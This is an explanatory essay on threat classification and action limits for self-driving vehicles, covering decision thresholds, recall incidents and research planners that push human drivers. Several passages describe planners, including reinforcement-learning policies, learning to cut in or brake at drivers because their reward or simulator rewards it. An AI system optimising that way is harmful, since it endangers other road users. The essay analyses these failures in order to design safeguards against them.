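Let p be the probability that the other driver is dangerous. If the vehicle responds to a harmless driver, it has made a false alarm, which costs C_false. If it fails to respond to a dangerous one, it has made a miss, which costs C_miss. The expected cost of responding is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of not responding is p × C_miss. Responding is therefore better when:

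p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The unit of harm doesn't matter, because only the ratio affects the result. Suppose that a miss does 100 units of harm and that giving a harmless driver extra room does 1. The threshold for giving room is then 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Blocking a harmless driver endangers that driver and everyone behind, so suppose it does 200 units of harm. The threshold for blocking is then 200 ÷ 300, or about 67%.

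The formula assumes that the response always works and does no harm when the driver really is dangerous. That is roughly true of giving room, but not of blocking. If blocking a dangerous driver worked only half the time, it would reduce harm by 50 on average instead of 100, and the threshold would rise to 200 ÷ 250, or 80%. If it also caused 60 worth of new harm on average, because some dangerous drivers would crash into the vehicle or swerve into somebody else, it would do more harm than it prevented, and blocking would not be justified even at a probability of 100%.

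The formula also adds up harm across people, which is not allowed under the duty-of-care principles of D'Amato and colleagues when it would endanger a bystander. A developer who accepts those principles can still use the formula to choose between ways of keeping clear of the other driver, but not to decide whether to endanger a bystander for someone else's safety.

### Most flagged drivers are harmless

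The next step is to work out p. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 1 driver in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector flags 95% of dangerous drivers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 drivers, 100 are dangerous and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless and it flags 999 of those. The probability that a flagged driver is dangerous is:

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

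More than nine in ten flags are therefore false alarms, although the detector sounds very accurate. Given the consequences described above, an 8.7% chance that a flag is correct easily justifies giving room but is far too low to justify a block.

False alarms add up quickly across a fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 driverless vehicles in November. If each vehicle in a fleet of that size met 500 drivers a day, this imaginary detector would flag more than 22,000 harmless people daily. Hardly any of them would notice a robotaxi leaving a few extra metres, but blocking that many people would quickly force the fleet off the road.

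The result depends heavily on how common dangerous drivers are:

| Share of drivers who are dangerous | Probability that a flagged driver is dangerous |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

In the top row, a flag isn't quite enough to justify even giving the other driver more room. The bottom row could easily describe a training set, though it doesn't match any real road. Dangerous drivers are rare, so engineers may collect equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples to give the software enough to learn from. Unless they correct for this afterwards, the detector will output a 99% probability for a driver whose true probability is 8.7%, and the first flag will pass the threshold for blocking.

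### Counting the same evidence twice

A second flag can lead to a similar error if the software wrongly treats it as independent of the first. In this example, a dangerous driver is 95 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (95% against 1%). After one flag, the odds that the driver is dangerous are 95 to 999, or about 0.095. Multiplying those odds by 95 again would give about 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the driver is dangerous.

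The two flags are very unlikely to be independent. If the detector flagged a harmless driver for dodging potholes, there are probably more potholes ahead. Suppose that after a first flag, the detector flags a harmless driver again 80% of the time and a dangerous driver again 99% of the time. A dangerous driver is then only 1.24 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged again, so the second flag raises the probability that the driver is dangerous from 8.7% to about 10.5%. The table compares this with the mistaken calculation, using the same penalties as before and a middle case in which the penalty for a false alarm is 50.

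| Response | Threshold | One flag (8.7%) | Two flags, properly weighed (10.5%) | Two flags, treated as independent (90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving room | 1% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hard braking with a car close behind | 33% | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Blocking | 67% | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |

A vehicle can mistake related evidence for independent evidence in several ways. Its software checks the same car many times a second, and each check uses almost the same data as the last. Two detectors may make the same errors because their developers trained them on the same clips. A second vehicle may receive a flag from the first and add its own, although both saw the same swerve around an obstacle. Pooling the underlying data, as in the patent document on recognising unsafe driving early, is safer than pooling conclusions, because software can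 check whether two records describe the same swerve.

The vehicle can also provoke the driving it treats as evidence of a threat. If it closes a gap, the other driver may brake sharply or swerve around it. A detector that ignores the cause will count this as further dangerous driving, which raises p and makes a stronger response more likely. One remedy is for the detector to ignore the other driver's actions for a few seconds after the vehicle makes a manoeuvre that affects them. The detector would then miss some bad driving, but the vehicle could still brake to avoid a collision without using the score.

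### Why a high threshold isn't a ban

A designer can't rule out blocking just by setting its threshold very high. Raising the harm assigned to a false alarm from 200 to 10,000 raises the threshold to 99%, but a third flag, wrongly treated as independent, takes the estimated probability to 99.9%. As long as the response is supposed to help and both harms are finite, the formula always gives a threshold below 100%, which overconfident software can exceed.

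A developer can also lower the threshold for blocking unintentionally. Suppose that after a crash, a developer raises the penalty for a miss from 100 to 1,000 so that its vehicles give dangerous drivers more room. If the penalty for a false alarm stays at 200, the threshold for blocking drops from 67% to 17%, though the engineers who made the change may never have considered blocking.

A designer who wants to forbid an action has to remove it from the planner's options, as a later section explains, because a threshold alone cannot reliably rule it out. A threshold above 100% would block the action, but a later engineer could mistake the number for an error and correct it. Tolksdorf and colleagues did something similar to removing an option with their test vehicle. Its emergency steering must stay within the lane, in line with regulation, however low the estimated risk of leaving the lane.

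What thresholds can do well is choose between responses that would be acceptable even if the classification turned out to be wrong.

### When a label should start, stop and expire

The probability changes many times a second, so the designer also has to decide how quickly the vehicle should react to changes.

A persistence window requires the probability to stay above the threshold for a set time before the vehicle responds. A one-second window filters out a glitch that lasts 0.3 seconds, but not an error with a lasting cause, such as a badly surfaced road. The window also delays the response, which matters more when there is less time left before a collision. If the weaving car is 40 m ahead and the gap is shrinking at 5 m/s, waiting one second still leaves seven, so the delay hardly matters. If the car has cut in 10 m ahead at the same closing speed, waiting one second uses up half the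 time left. Persistence windows therefore suit responses to a driver-behaviour score but are dangerous in responses to collision risk.

Using separate thresholds to start and end a response keeps the vehicle from repeatedly switching it on and off. If both thresholds are 1% and the probability varies between 0.9% and 1.1%, the vehicle keeps dropping back and closing up again, and the driver behind sees its brake lights flicker for no obvious reason. If the response starts at 1% and ends only below 0.5%, the vehicle drops back once and stays back. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it for the same reason.

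A label should also expire, because a driver who was weaving ten minutes ago may have put the phone away, or the tracking software may since have attached the label to a different car. One simple method is to halve the weight of old evidence every minute. In the example, one flag multiplies the odds by 95. Without another flag, that factor falls to about 48 after one minute and 24 after two. The probability falls from 8.7% to below the 0.5% switch-off value in a little over four minutes.

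An instruction needs the opposite treatment. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American vehicle safety regulator, concerns robotaxis that stopped for school buses. In certain circumstances they set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a comparable failure at an intersection, where a Waymo following an officer's directions was involved in a collision after the officer was temporarily hidden from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which isn't an especially strong source, dates the crash to 8 May 2026 and reports that the officer had waved the robotaxi to a stop, but it rolled forward after crossing traffic blocked its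 view.

Both cases involved deciding how long the vehicle should rely on an earlier observation, though neither involved a threat label, as far as these accounts show. A threat label should lapse unless fresh evidence supports it, because the driver may well be harmless. An order to stay put should last until there is evidence that it has ended, because moving too early can kill a child getting off a bus, while waiting too long causes a delay of some seconds and perhaps some honking.

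Fixing this may be harder than it seems. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into Waymo's vehicles passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed its fix.

### What happened when designers got the balance wrong

The best-known example of a misplaced delay is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test vehicle struck in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the vehicle's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her movement history, so it did not predict that she would cross the vehicle's path.

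The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber's engineers, concerned about false alarms, had built in a one-second delay, called "action suppression", before any emergency response. During that second the vehicle held back its braking so that the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle sounded an alert and started to slow. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (about 17 m/s).

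A rough calculation shows how much the delay may have increased the impact speed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle was travelling at about 43 mph (19 m/s) and was roughly 23 m away. If it had begun braking at 7 m/s² then, it would have reached her at about 7 m/s. This estimate is optimistic, because brakes take time to build up force and Uber's software also limited how abruptly the vehicle could brake. Even so, a pedestrian is far more likely to survive an impact at 7 m/s than one at 17 m/s.

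The delay was one of several failures. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety management. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

Uber's mistake was to give false alarms the same weight in every situation. A false alarm meant unnecessary hard braking, which is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous, while a miss meant a death. A one-second wait would have been reasonable before dropping back from a driver who seemed a bit erratic, but Uber applied it to a collision that was about a second away.

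Unwarranted braking shows why Uber's engineers worried about false alarms. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after drivers complained of sudden braking for no apparent reason. It also investigated automatic braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord, and in 2024 it moved that investigation to a more advanced stage covering about three million vehicles.

A more relevant case involves Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. NHTSA opened an investigation in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise vehicle braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind, and that road user then hit it. Hard braking is one of the worst responses to a danger from behind, whatever the software was computing. Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 robotaxis over hard braking in 2024.

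The US federal standard on automatic emergency braking, adopted in 2024, includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Both tests are run at 80 km/h, and the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 m/s². If a vehicle braked this hard to a stop, the driver following 20 m behind in the earlier example would have to brake at a little over 2.5 m/s², which an attentive person can manage.

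Two staged scenes can reveal a gross fault, but they don't measure how often a system brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. Neither scene includes a driver the software could mistake for a dangerous one. Carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply. The industry's main trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so a developer should check which version and deadline now apply.

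A planner can also give avoidance too much weight. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July, describes robotaxis that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It says the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second possibility shows a limit of the illustrative cost of 1 for giving room, which assumes that the room is empty. If the only space to move into is a closed lane with people working in it, a false alarm could cost 100 or more, and the threshold would be at least 50% instead of 1%. The planner therefore has to calculate the cost of each path separately, because a fixed cost for "moving away" would hide the cases in which moving away is dangerous.

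### When the weaving car belongs to the police

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were slowing traffic on northbound Interstate 280 to clear debris from the road. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that a driverless Waymo tried to pass them. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This gives a crew further up the road time to work.

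In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter reports that video from another car shows the Waymo edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and then hesitating. One patrol car then swerved into the gap. The CHP confirmed that several officers had used their cars to stop the Waymo from passing, and said that it eventually complied and stayed back with the other traffic.

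Judged by movement alone, the patrol cars were driving badly. The lane-following measure of Cheung and colleagues would count their zigzagging as weaving, unless they stayed in each lane long enough for it to register as a lane change. Their relative speed would add almost no evidence of bad driving, because they were holding everyone else back. Google's 2013 list of telltale behaviours includes changing lanes excessively without cause. The patrol cars had a cause, but it was lying on the road ahead of them. The officer who swerved into the gap also acted as a hostile driver might, by watching where the vehicle was going and cutting it off, but this interference was lawful and sensible.

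None of this shows how the Waymo interpreted the patrol cars. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, asks whether a Waymo can recognise law enforcement without flashing lights, but he is speculating. Waymo had not answered questions about the incident when Police1 published its report. The company's later statement, in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, mentions only encounters with construction zones on another freeway. The software may have recognised the police but misjudged what they wanted, or treated them as ordinary slow cars with a gap between them, but these accounts give no evidence that it rated them as a threat.

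California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing the traffic break and an incident in which three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the ban will last until the company shows that its vehicles can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

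The cost rule allows for only two kinds of driver, dangerous and harmless, so it doesn't cover an officer running a traffic break, who is neither. The break also changes which form of avoidance is right. Passing a weaving car from two lanes away is normally careful driving, but the CHP was trying to prevent drivers from passing.

Invented numbers show how much the missing category can matter. Suppose the vehicle comes up behind a weaving car that is harmless with a probability of 90%, dangerous with 8%, and a patrol car running a traffic break with 2%. Staying behind costs 1 in every case. Passing costs nothing if the driver is harmless, 10 if the driver is dangerous and 100 if it is a traffic break, because there may be people on the road ahead. The expected cost of passing is:

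(0.90 × 0) + (0.08 × 10) + (0.02 × 100) = 2.8

The vehicle should therefore stay behind. A planner that didn't include traffic breaks as an explanation would put the 2% under "harmless", calculate a cost of 0.8 and pass. Flashing lights or police markings should raise the probability of a traffic break far above 2%, which would make staying behind clearly better. But staying behind is reasonable even before the vehicle has identified the driver, because the cost is low under all three explanations.

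## Keeping the planner from pushing other drivers

The thresholds described so far assume that blocking is a separate response, triggered under its own conditions. Many planners instead generate thousands of candidate paths and speeds, score each one, and select the best. If the best-scoring candidate blocks another car, no threshold applies, because the software doesn't treat blocking as a separate action.

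Whether such a path can score well depends on how the planner predicts other people. Some planners predict another car's path and then treat it as fixed. Cutting in front of that car scores poorly, because the forecast shows it driving on and hitting the self-driving vehicle. If the planner also predicts how the driver will react, the forecast shows the driver braking and a gap opening, so cutting in can score well.

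### A reward that depends on someone else's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that predicts reactions. It does two calculations, one inside the other. Let x be the current positions and speeds, u_R the steering and speed commands that the self-driving car might follow over the next few moments, and u_H the commands that the human driver might follow. The inner calculation predicts the human's response to a given plan by finding the commands that maximise the human's reward, R_H:

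u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The outer calculation finds the car's best plan, given that response:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The car's reward, R_R, might consist of points for speed and large deductions for collisions. It depends on how the human responds, so a manoeuvre can score well because of what it makes the human do. The researchers obtained the human's reward, R_H, by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded driving a reward that would explain it.

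The planner improves its plan in small steps, and Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives the formula for the direction of each step. In words, it is:

change in R_R = (effect of the human's actions on R_R × effect of the car's plan on the human's actions) + direct effect of the car's plan on R_R

A planner comes to push other drivers through the product in brackets. If a designer sets it to zero, the planner still keeps clear of the other car's predicted path but is not rewarded for changing that path. A poster by Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues with the same title as their paper shows the difference at a lane change. The planner that treats the human as a moving obstacle merges behind the human's car, while the one that predicts the human's reactions merges ahead and relies on the human to brake.

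Sadigh's thesis reports a test with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. In the control condition, the car's reward covered only ordinary aims such as speed and avoiding collisions. In the other condition, the researchers added a term for a particular effect on the human:

- To slow the human down, they subtracted the square of the human's speed from the car's reward. The car merged in front, and people drove significantly slower than in the control condition (p < 0.0001).
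- To move the human sideways, they rewarded the human's position to the left or right. The car straddled two lanes, and people moved significantly towards the rewarded side.
- To get the human to cross an intersection first, they rewarded the human's progress. The car backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first (p < 0.0001).

The researchers programmed none of these manoeuvres directly. The car can push other drivers without the added term, as the 2016 paper reports that it also merges in front of people to reach its own goal faster.

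The study shows that the method can change what people do on average. It gives little idea of how often someone would refuse to give way, because it tested only ten people, in a simulator where they couldn't be hurt. Their reactions also differed somewhat from the model's predictions.

A more important limitation for threat classification is that the model assumes the human takes the car's plan as given and makes the best of it. Sadigh writes that this would "certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", though she expects it to be good enough for everyday driving. A driver who speeds up in anger to close a gap isn't behaving as the model predicts, so the planner would be most likely to overestimate the effect of pushing on the drivers a threat label is supposed to identify.

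### Probing a driver, then blocking the lane

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, went further by having the car run small experiments on the driver before influencing them. They did this in a numerical simulation, with a standard traffic formula in place of the human. Their aim was efficiency, not defence against a threat. They wanted a fast driver stuck behind a slower self-driving car to move into the faster lane, which in their view many people won't do unless something blocks them.

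In the first scenario, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s in the outer lane of a two-lane highway, with the human 100 m behind. The human wants to drive at 25 m/s, but the software isn't given this speed. It starts with 30 possible desired speeds, all equally probable. Whenever the human accelerates or brakes, the software calculates how likely that action would be for a driver with each desired speed, and updates the probabilities.

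If the self-driving car only watches the driver behind it, it misjudges how fast that driver wants to go, because a driver stuck behind it at 20 m/s looks like someone who wants to drive at 20 m/s. The car therefore alternates between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing, in which it makes the speed changes it expects to shift its probability estimates the most. Speeding up would be an obvious probe, since it lets the follower speed up too.

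After 50 seconds, the most probable desired speed was 23.56 m/s. A comparison car that only watched arrived at 19.86 m/s.

The estimate was above the researchers' cutoff of 23 m/s, so the car went on to the influencing stage. It held its speed until it neared the widest gap between the cars in the inner lane, then braked to block the human, who changed lanes soon afterwards. The human's speed rose by about 20%, so the block left the driver better off in this simulation. The other cars in the inner lane had to adjust their speeds, but Wang and colleagues measured this disturbance and considered it manageable.

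The driver's estimated speed only just met the cutoff for blocking. The two published estimates are three steps apart on the list of possible speeds, so each step is about 1.2 m/s if the list is evenly spaced. An estimate one step lower would have been 22.3 m/s, and the car would not have blocked. The cutoff also doesn't account for uncertainty in the estimate, because it applies to the most probable speed even if the other 29 are together more probable.

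Braking in front of someone so that they leave the lane is interference, because it works only if they react. Replacing "desired speed above 23 m/s" with "probability of being dangerous above 67%" would be a small change to the code, and the otherwise unchanged procedure would then block a suspected threat. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sadigh proposed this change.

Sadigh had already tried probing with real people. Her planner added a reward for reducing its uncertainty about whether the driver was attentive. Eight people drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone, while the self-driving car edged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into an intersection. Probing identified distracted drivers better than watching did. Across both methods, the software's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 66% for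 attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones.

A probe is most informative when attentive and distracted drivers would react differently. On the road, the attentive driver often brakes and the distracted one doesn't, so the most informative probes can also be the most dangerous. Sadigh's car did retreat, or brake less, when the driver seemed distracted. But she also reports that the car's ordinary reward, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, was not enough to keep it from coming dangerously close to the human's car in some cases, and even colliding with it.

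Wang and colleagues similarly treated safety as another term in the reward, with a weight they chose by trial. In such a design, the safety of a probe depends on whether that weight is large enough.

### Why engineers want influence anyway

A planner that never counts on cooperation can also cause problems. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) accept that treating human-driven cars as moving obstacles is physically safe, but say it makes a car defensive and hard for others to read. In their tests, planning that accounted for how drivers would react to the car was more efficient.

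A planner that avoids influencing other drivers can also make them brake. In the second scenario of Wang and colleagues, the vehicle's lane is ending and the cars in the next lane are close together. A conservative vehicle would probably wait for all of them to pass before merging, and would come almost to a stop. The driver behind it would then have to brake hard too.

In that scenario, the vehicle uses probing to help the human driver behind it merge. It estimates how much room the driver needs, moves over first, and then slows to open a gap of that size. The estimate was about 48 m with probing and 109 m from watching alone. The smaller gap reduced speeding up and slowing down for everyone, by about 38% for the cars already in the lane. The cars behind still have to slow for the gap, but nobody has to force their way in.

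*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more ambitious method. Self-driving cars can follow each other more closely than people can, but only when no human-driven car is between them. In this method, the self-driving cars first move into certain lanes. Any that has a human driver behind it then slows down until that person changes lanes, and the self-driving cars close the gap.

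Their example uses cars 4 m long, with a gap of 11 m between two self-driving cars and 30 m in every other case. Suppose that half the cars drive themselves. In random order, a car and the one ahead are both self-driving a quarter of the time, so the average space per car is:

(0.25 × 11) + (0.75 × 30) + 4 = 29.25 m

That gives about 34 cars per kilometre of lane. If all the self-driving cars are together, half the gaps are short:

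(0.5 × 11) + (0.5 × 30) + 4 = 24.5 m

This gives about 41 cars per kilometre, an increase of 19%. The researchers calculate a maximum gain of about 20% for any mix of cars with these gaps, and note that 20% more capacity halves the delay from congestion in a common traffic formula.

Halving congestion delay would be a large benefit, but the evidence for the method is a simulation of 20 cars on a two-lane road with no real people. The drivers who are pushed aside also haven't agreed to it. A road authority could separate the cars with a marked lane, so that drivers would know what to do without a vehicle braking in front of them. That would need a public decision, which seems right for a scheme that moves thousands of people out of their lanes.

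Traffic smoothing affects other drivers more gently. Lazar and colleagues cite field experiments, published in 2018, in which automated vehicles dissipated stop-and-go waves. Suppose the traffic ahead alternates between ten seconds at 15 m/s and ten seconds at 5 m/s. A vehicle that holds a steady 10 m/s lets the gap in front grow by 50 m and then shrink again, so the drivers behind it no longer have to brake every 20 seconds. The vehicle limits their speed at any moment but doesn't lower their average speed.

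An overview of the influence research in *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), a collection of symposium papers, calls the resulting driving "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". In 2025, news outlets reported that Waymo's robotaxis had begun to drive more assertively.

A robotaxi may be called "assertive" for moving off promptly when it is its turn at a four-way stop, or for squeezing in front of a car and making it brake. The first doesn't require influencing other drivers. Assertive driving doesn't show what kind of planner a vehicle has, because a planner that treats its predictions of other drivers as fixed can also be set to accept smaller gaps. An assessor would learn more by measuring, before and after a software update, how much the vehicle makes other drivers brake.

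### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, saw that planners which predict reactions were starting to cut people off. Their remedy is to add the other driver's inconvenience to the car's own cost (a planner that minimises cost works in the same way as one that maximises reward):

total cost = C_self + λ × C_courtesy

C_courtesy = max(0, C_human − C_alternative)

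C_self covers the car's own aims, including safety and speed. C_human is the human's cost under the car's plan, and C_alternative is what that cost would have been in a better situation for the human. The weight λ sets how much courtesy counts. The "max" adds a penalty when the car's plan leaves the human worse off than in the alternative, but gives no reward when it leaves the human better off.

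Suppose C_self is 5 for merging ahead and 8 for merging behind. Merging ahead raises the human's cost from 10 to 14, so its C_courtesy is 4. Merging behind leaves the human's cost at 10, so its total cost is 8 whatever the value of λ. With λ at 0.5, the total for merging ahead is 5 + 2 = 7, and the car merges ahead. With λ at 1, that total rises to 9, and the car merges behind.

The simulations showed the same pattern. With no weight on courtesy, the car merged into a small gap and the human braked. As the weight rose, the car left more room and the human braked less, until the human could keep a steady speed. When the human started out slightly faster, the courteous car merged behind them instead. At an intersection, the courteous car waited for an oncoming driver before turning left, while the car with no weight on courtesy made that driver brake.

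The result depends on the alternative that the designer chooses. Sun and colleagues tried three:

- The car isn't there at all.
- The car does everything it can to help the human.
- The car carries on as it was.

In one test, a human driver was turning right into the self-driving car's path. The car slowed to let the human go first under the first two alternatives, but under the third it went first, because continuing without slowing counted as causing no inconvenience.

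The third alternative, in which the vehicle continues what it is already doing, would be a bad choice for preventing interference. The courtesy term might discourage the vehicle from starting to block a driver, but it would not penalize the vehicle for continuing. The first alternative, in which the vehicle is absent, avoids this problem because a blocked driver would have been better off that way.

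Courtesy to one driver can also lead a self-driving car to interfere with another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the self-driving car's lane, so it had to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. Another car was waiting behind the self-driving car. When the weight on courtesy to the human was high enough, the self-driving car backed up to block the car behind until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues describe this as collaborative but say it may not be practical on real roads. The car behind was a software agent that didn't count towards the courtesy term. If a person had been in it, the self-driving car would have interfered with that person to help the oncoming driver.

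Counting everyone's inconvenience would help, but adding it up would still let the planner obstruct one person for the convenience of several. A separate limit on the inconvenience to each person prevents this, and fits the principle of D'Amato and colleagues that a vehicle owes its duty of care to each road user separately.

Sun and colleagues also found signs that people drive courteously. They took 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California, used 100 to learn a cost function and tested it on the other 53. The planned paths were closer to the drivers' actual paths when the cost function included the courtesy term. A developer could therefore copy the human value of λ, the courtesy weight, but the researchers warn that a model of human driving might not be what a car should optimise, and they consider the right weight hard to set.

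### When the reward outweighs the penalty

No finite weight is safe for every reward. Suppose that a planner gets r points for getting ahead of another car and loses w × b² points for imposed braking of b m/s². Cutting in then pays whenever r is greater than w × b², so the most braking that the planner will impose is:

b = √(r ÷ w)

With r at 4 and w at 0.5, the accepted braking is about 2.8 m/s², which is firm but manageable for most drivers. Quadrupling the reward doubles the accepted braking. The table compares this penalty with a hard limit of 2 m/s², which removes any path that exceeds it.

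| Reward for getting ahead | Most braking imposed with the penalty | Most braking imposed with the hard limit as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |
| 4 | 2.8 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 16 | 5.7 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 36 | 8.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

The last penalty value is close to the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road, so a driver who reacted even slightly late would probably hit the vehicle. A threat label could easily lead a developer to add such a reward. A developer who urgently wants the car to get away from dangerous drivers might add 32 points for getting past one, which would turn the second row into the fourth.

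A hard limit applies regardless of the size of the reward, but the developer has to decide what it measures. If it measures predicted braking, a manoeuvre passes when the planner predicts that the other driver will swerve into the next lane instead of braking. The check should therefore calculate how hard the other driver would have to brake to stay in lane, assuming a reaction time long enough for a distracted driver.

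The limit also needs an exception for emergencies. A vehicle that brakes for a child may have to make the driver behind brake harder than 2 m/s². It makes sense to apply the strict limit to optional manoeuvres, such as merging ahead of another car instead of behind it. When the vehicle has no harmless option, it makes sense to use a fixed order of priorities.

Even a strict limit on braking would allow a gentle block, such as driving slowly beside a lorry so that nobody can pass. To prevent this, the designer also has to remove the incentive by giving the planner no reward for another driver's speed, lane or position. The term in Sadigh's study that subtracted the square of the human's speed is a clear example of what to leave out.

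### Keeping the threat label out of the reward

Labeling a driver a threat gives the planner an incentive to push that driver if the designer rewards it for making dangerous drivers less dangerous. Few designers would add such a reward without noticing the problem, but the same incentive can also arise in a less obvious way.

Suppose a planner penalizes being close to other cars, and a threat label multiplies that penalty by five. Cheung, Bera and Manocha's planner is similar, in that a driver's rating affects the penalty for driving close to that driver. Multiplying the penalty seems only to make the vehicle keep its distance.

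Suppose a tailgater is following the vehicle. The penalty for having the tailgater this close is 3 without the label and 15 with it. Changing lanes to let the tailgater past has a penalty of 6 for lost time. Braking briefly to make the tailgater back off has a total penalty of 4, which covers the lost time and the braking it forces on the tailgater.

| Option | No label, reaction predicted | Label, reaction predicted | Label, other car's path held fixed |
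| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | **3** | 15 | 15 |
| Change lane | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Brake to make the driver back off | 4 | **4** | 19 or more |

Bold marks the lowest cost in each column. Without the label, the vehicle carries on. With the label and a planner that predicts reactions, it brakes to scare off the tailgater, though nobody designed it to do so. If the planner holds the tailgater's path fixed, braking only brings the two cars closer together, and changing lanes has the lowest cost.

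So the threat label and the prediction of reactions can cause interference when combined, even if each is harmless alone. To prevent this, the planner should stop relying on a driver's cooperation once it has labeled them a threat. When merging in front of an ordinary driver, it may assume that they will slow down slightly. With a driver labeled a threat, it should assume no help and allow for a wider range of possible paths. This also makes sense because the model of human behavior is least reliable for hostile drivers.

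Labeling a driver a threat could still harm other people indirectly, because the vehicle might cut off a third driver while trying to get away. A limit on how hard the vehicle can make any other driver brake would prevent that.

### Planners that learn from experience or reason in words

All these remedies assume that engineers can find the relevant terms and change them, which is harder with reinforcement learning. In this method, software drives millions of simulated kilometres and learns to favour the actions that earn the most reward. The resulting policy may contain no separate prediction of human reactions. But if simulated drivers brake whenever the vehicle edges in, the policy can still learn to edge in, just as it learns to slow down for bends.

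Suppose a planner gains 4 points for cutting in and loses 1,000 for a crash. Cutting in then raises its expected score only if fewer than 4 in 1,000 drivers, or 1 in 250, fail to give way. In a simulator where everyone gives way, cutting in always raises the score. The traffic formula in Wang and colleagues' simulation makes each car respond to the one ahead. This is reasonable for studying traffic flow, but a policy trained with it would learn that people reliably brake. A developer should therefore include simulated drivers who are distracted, stubborn or angry, and record how much the policy makes all of them brake.

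Better training makes pushing less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a policy can still behave unexpectedly in situations that were rare in the simulator. A developer can add a separate check on each path the policy proposes, which works even if nobody understands how the policy chose the path.

A model that reasons in language might label a driver "aggressive" and conclude that the vehicle should "hold its position to discourage a merge". If that text feeds into the planner, the label affects the vehicle's path without appearing in any reward that an engineer could inspect. Assessors can search the written reasoning for such phrases, but it may not fully explain why the vehicle moved as it did.

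A developer can reduce the risk by restricting what the language model may send to the planner. The model's output could have a fixed set of fields for facts such as a closed lane or an officer directing traffic, and no field for advice on how to treat another driver.

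## Limiting the vehicle's actions whatever the threat level

A carefully designed reward makes interference less likely, but a software update or a gap in the training can bring it back. Action limits are rules that guard against this by removing or capping an action, regardless of how threatening another driver appears. Unlike a threshold, an action limit applies whatever the software's confidence level, and even when the planner gives that action the best score.

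Designers can build these limits in four layers. The first lists the responses the vehicle may make to a dangerous driver, and the second is an independent checker that rejects any path that breaks the rules. The third caps how hard the vehicle may make other people brake. The fourth is a safe fallback for when no ordinary path passes the checks.

### A list of permitted responses

A list of permitted responses is safer than a list of forbidden actions because omissions do less harm. If the permitted list misses something, the vehicle only loses a useful manoeuvre, which engineers can add after a review. A designer who lists forbidden actions might ban ramming and braking at tailgaters but overlook blocking another driver by travelling slowly beside a lorry, which the vehicle would then be free to do.

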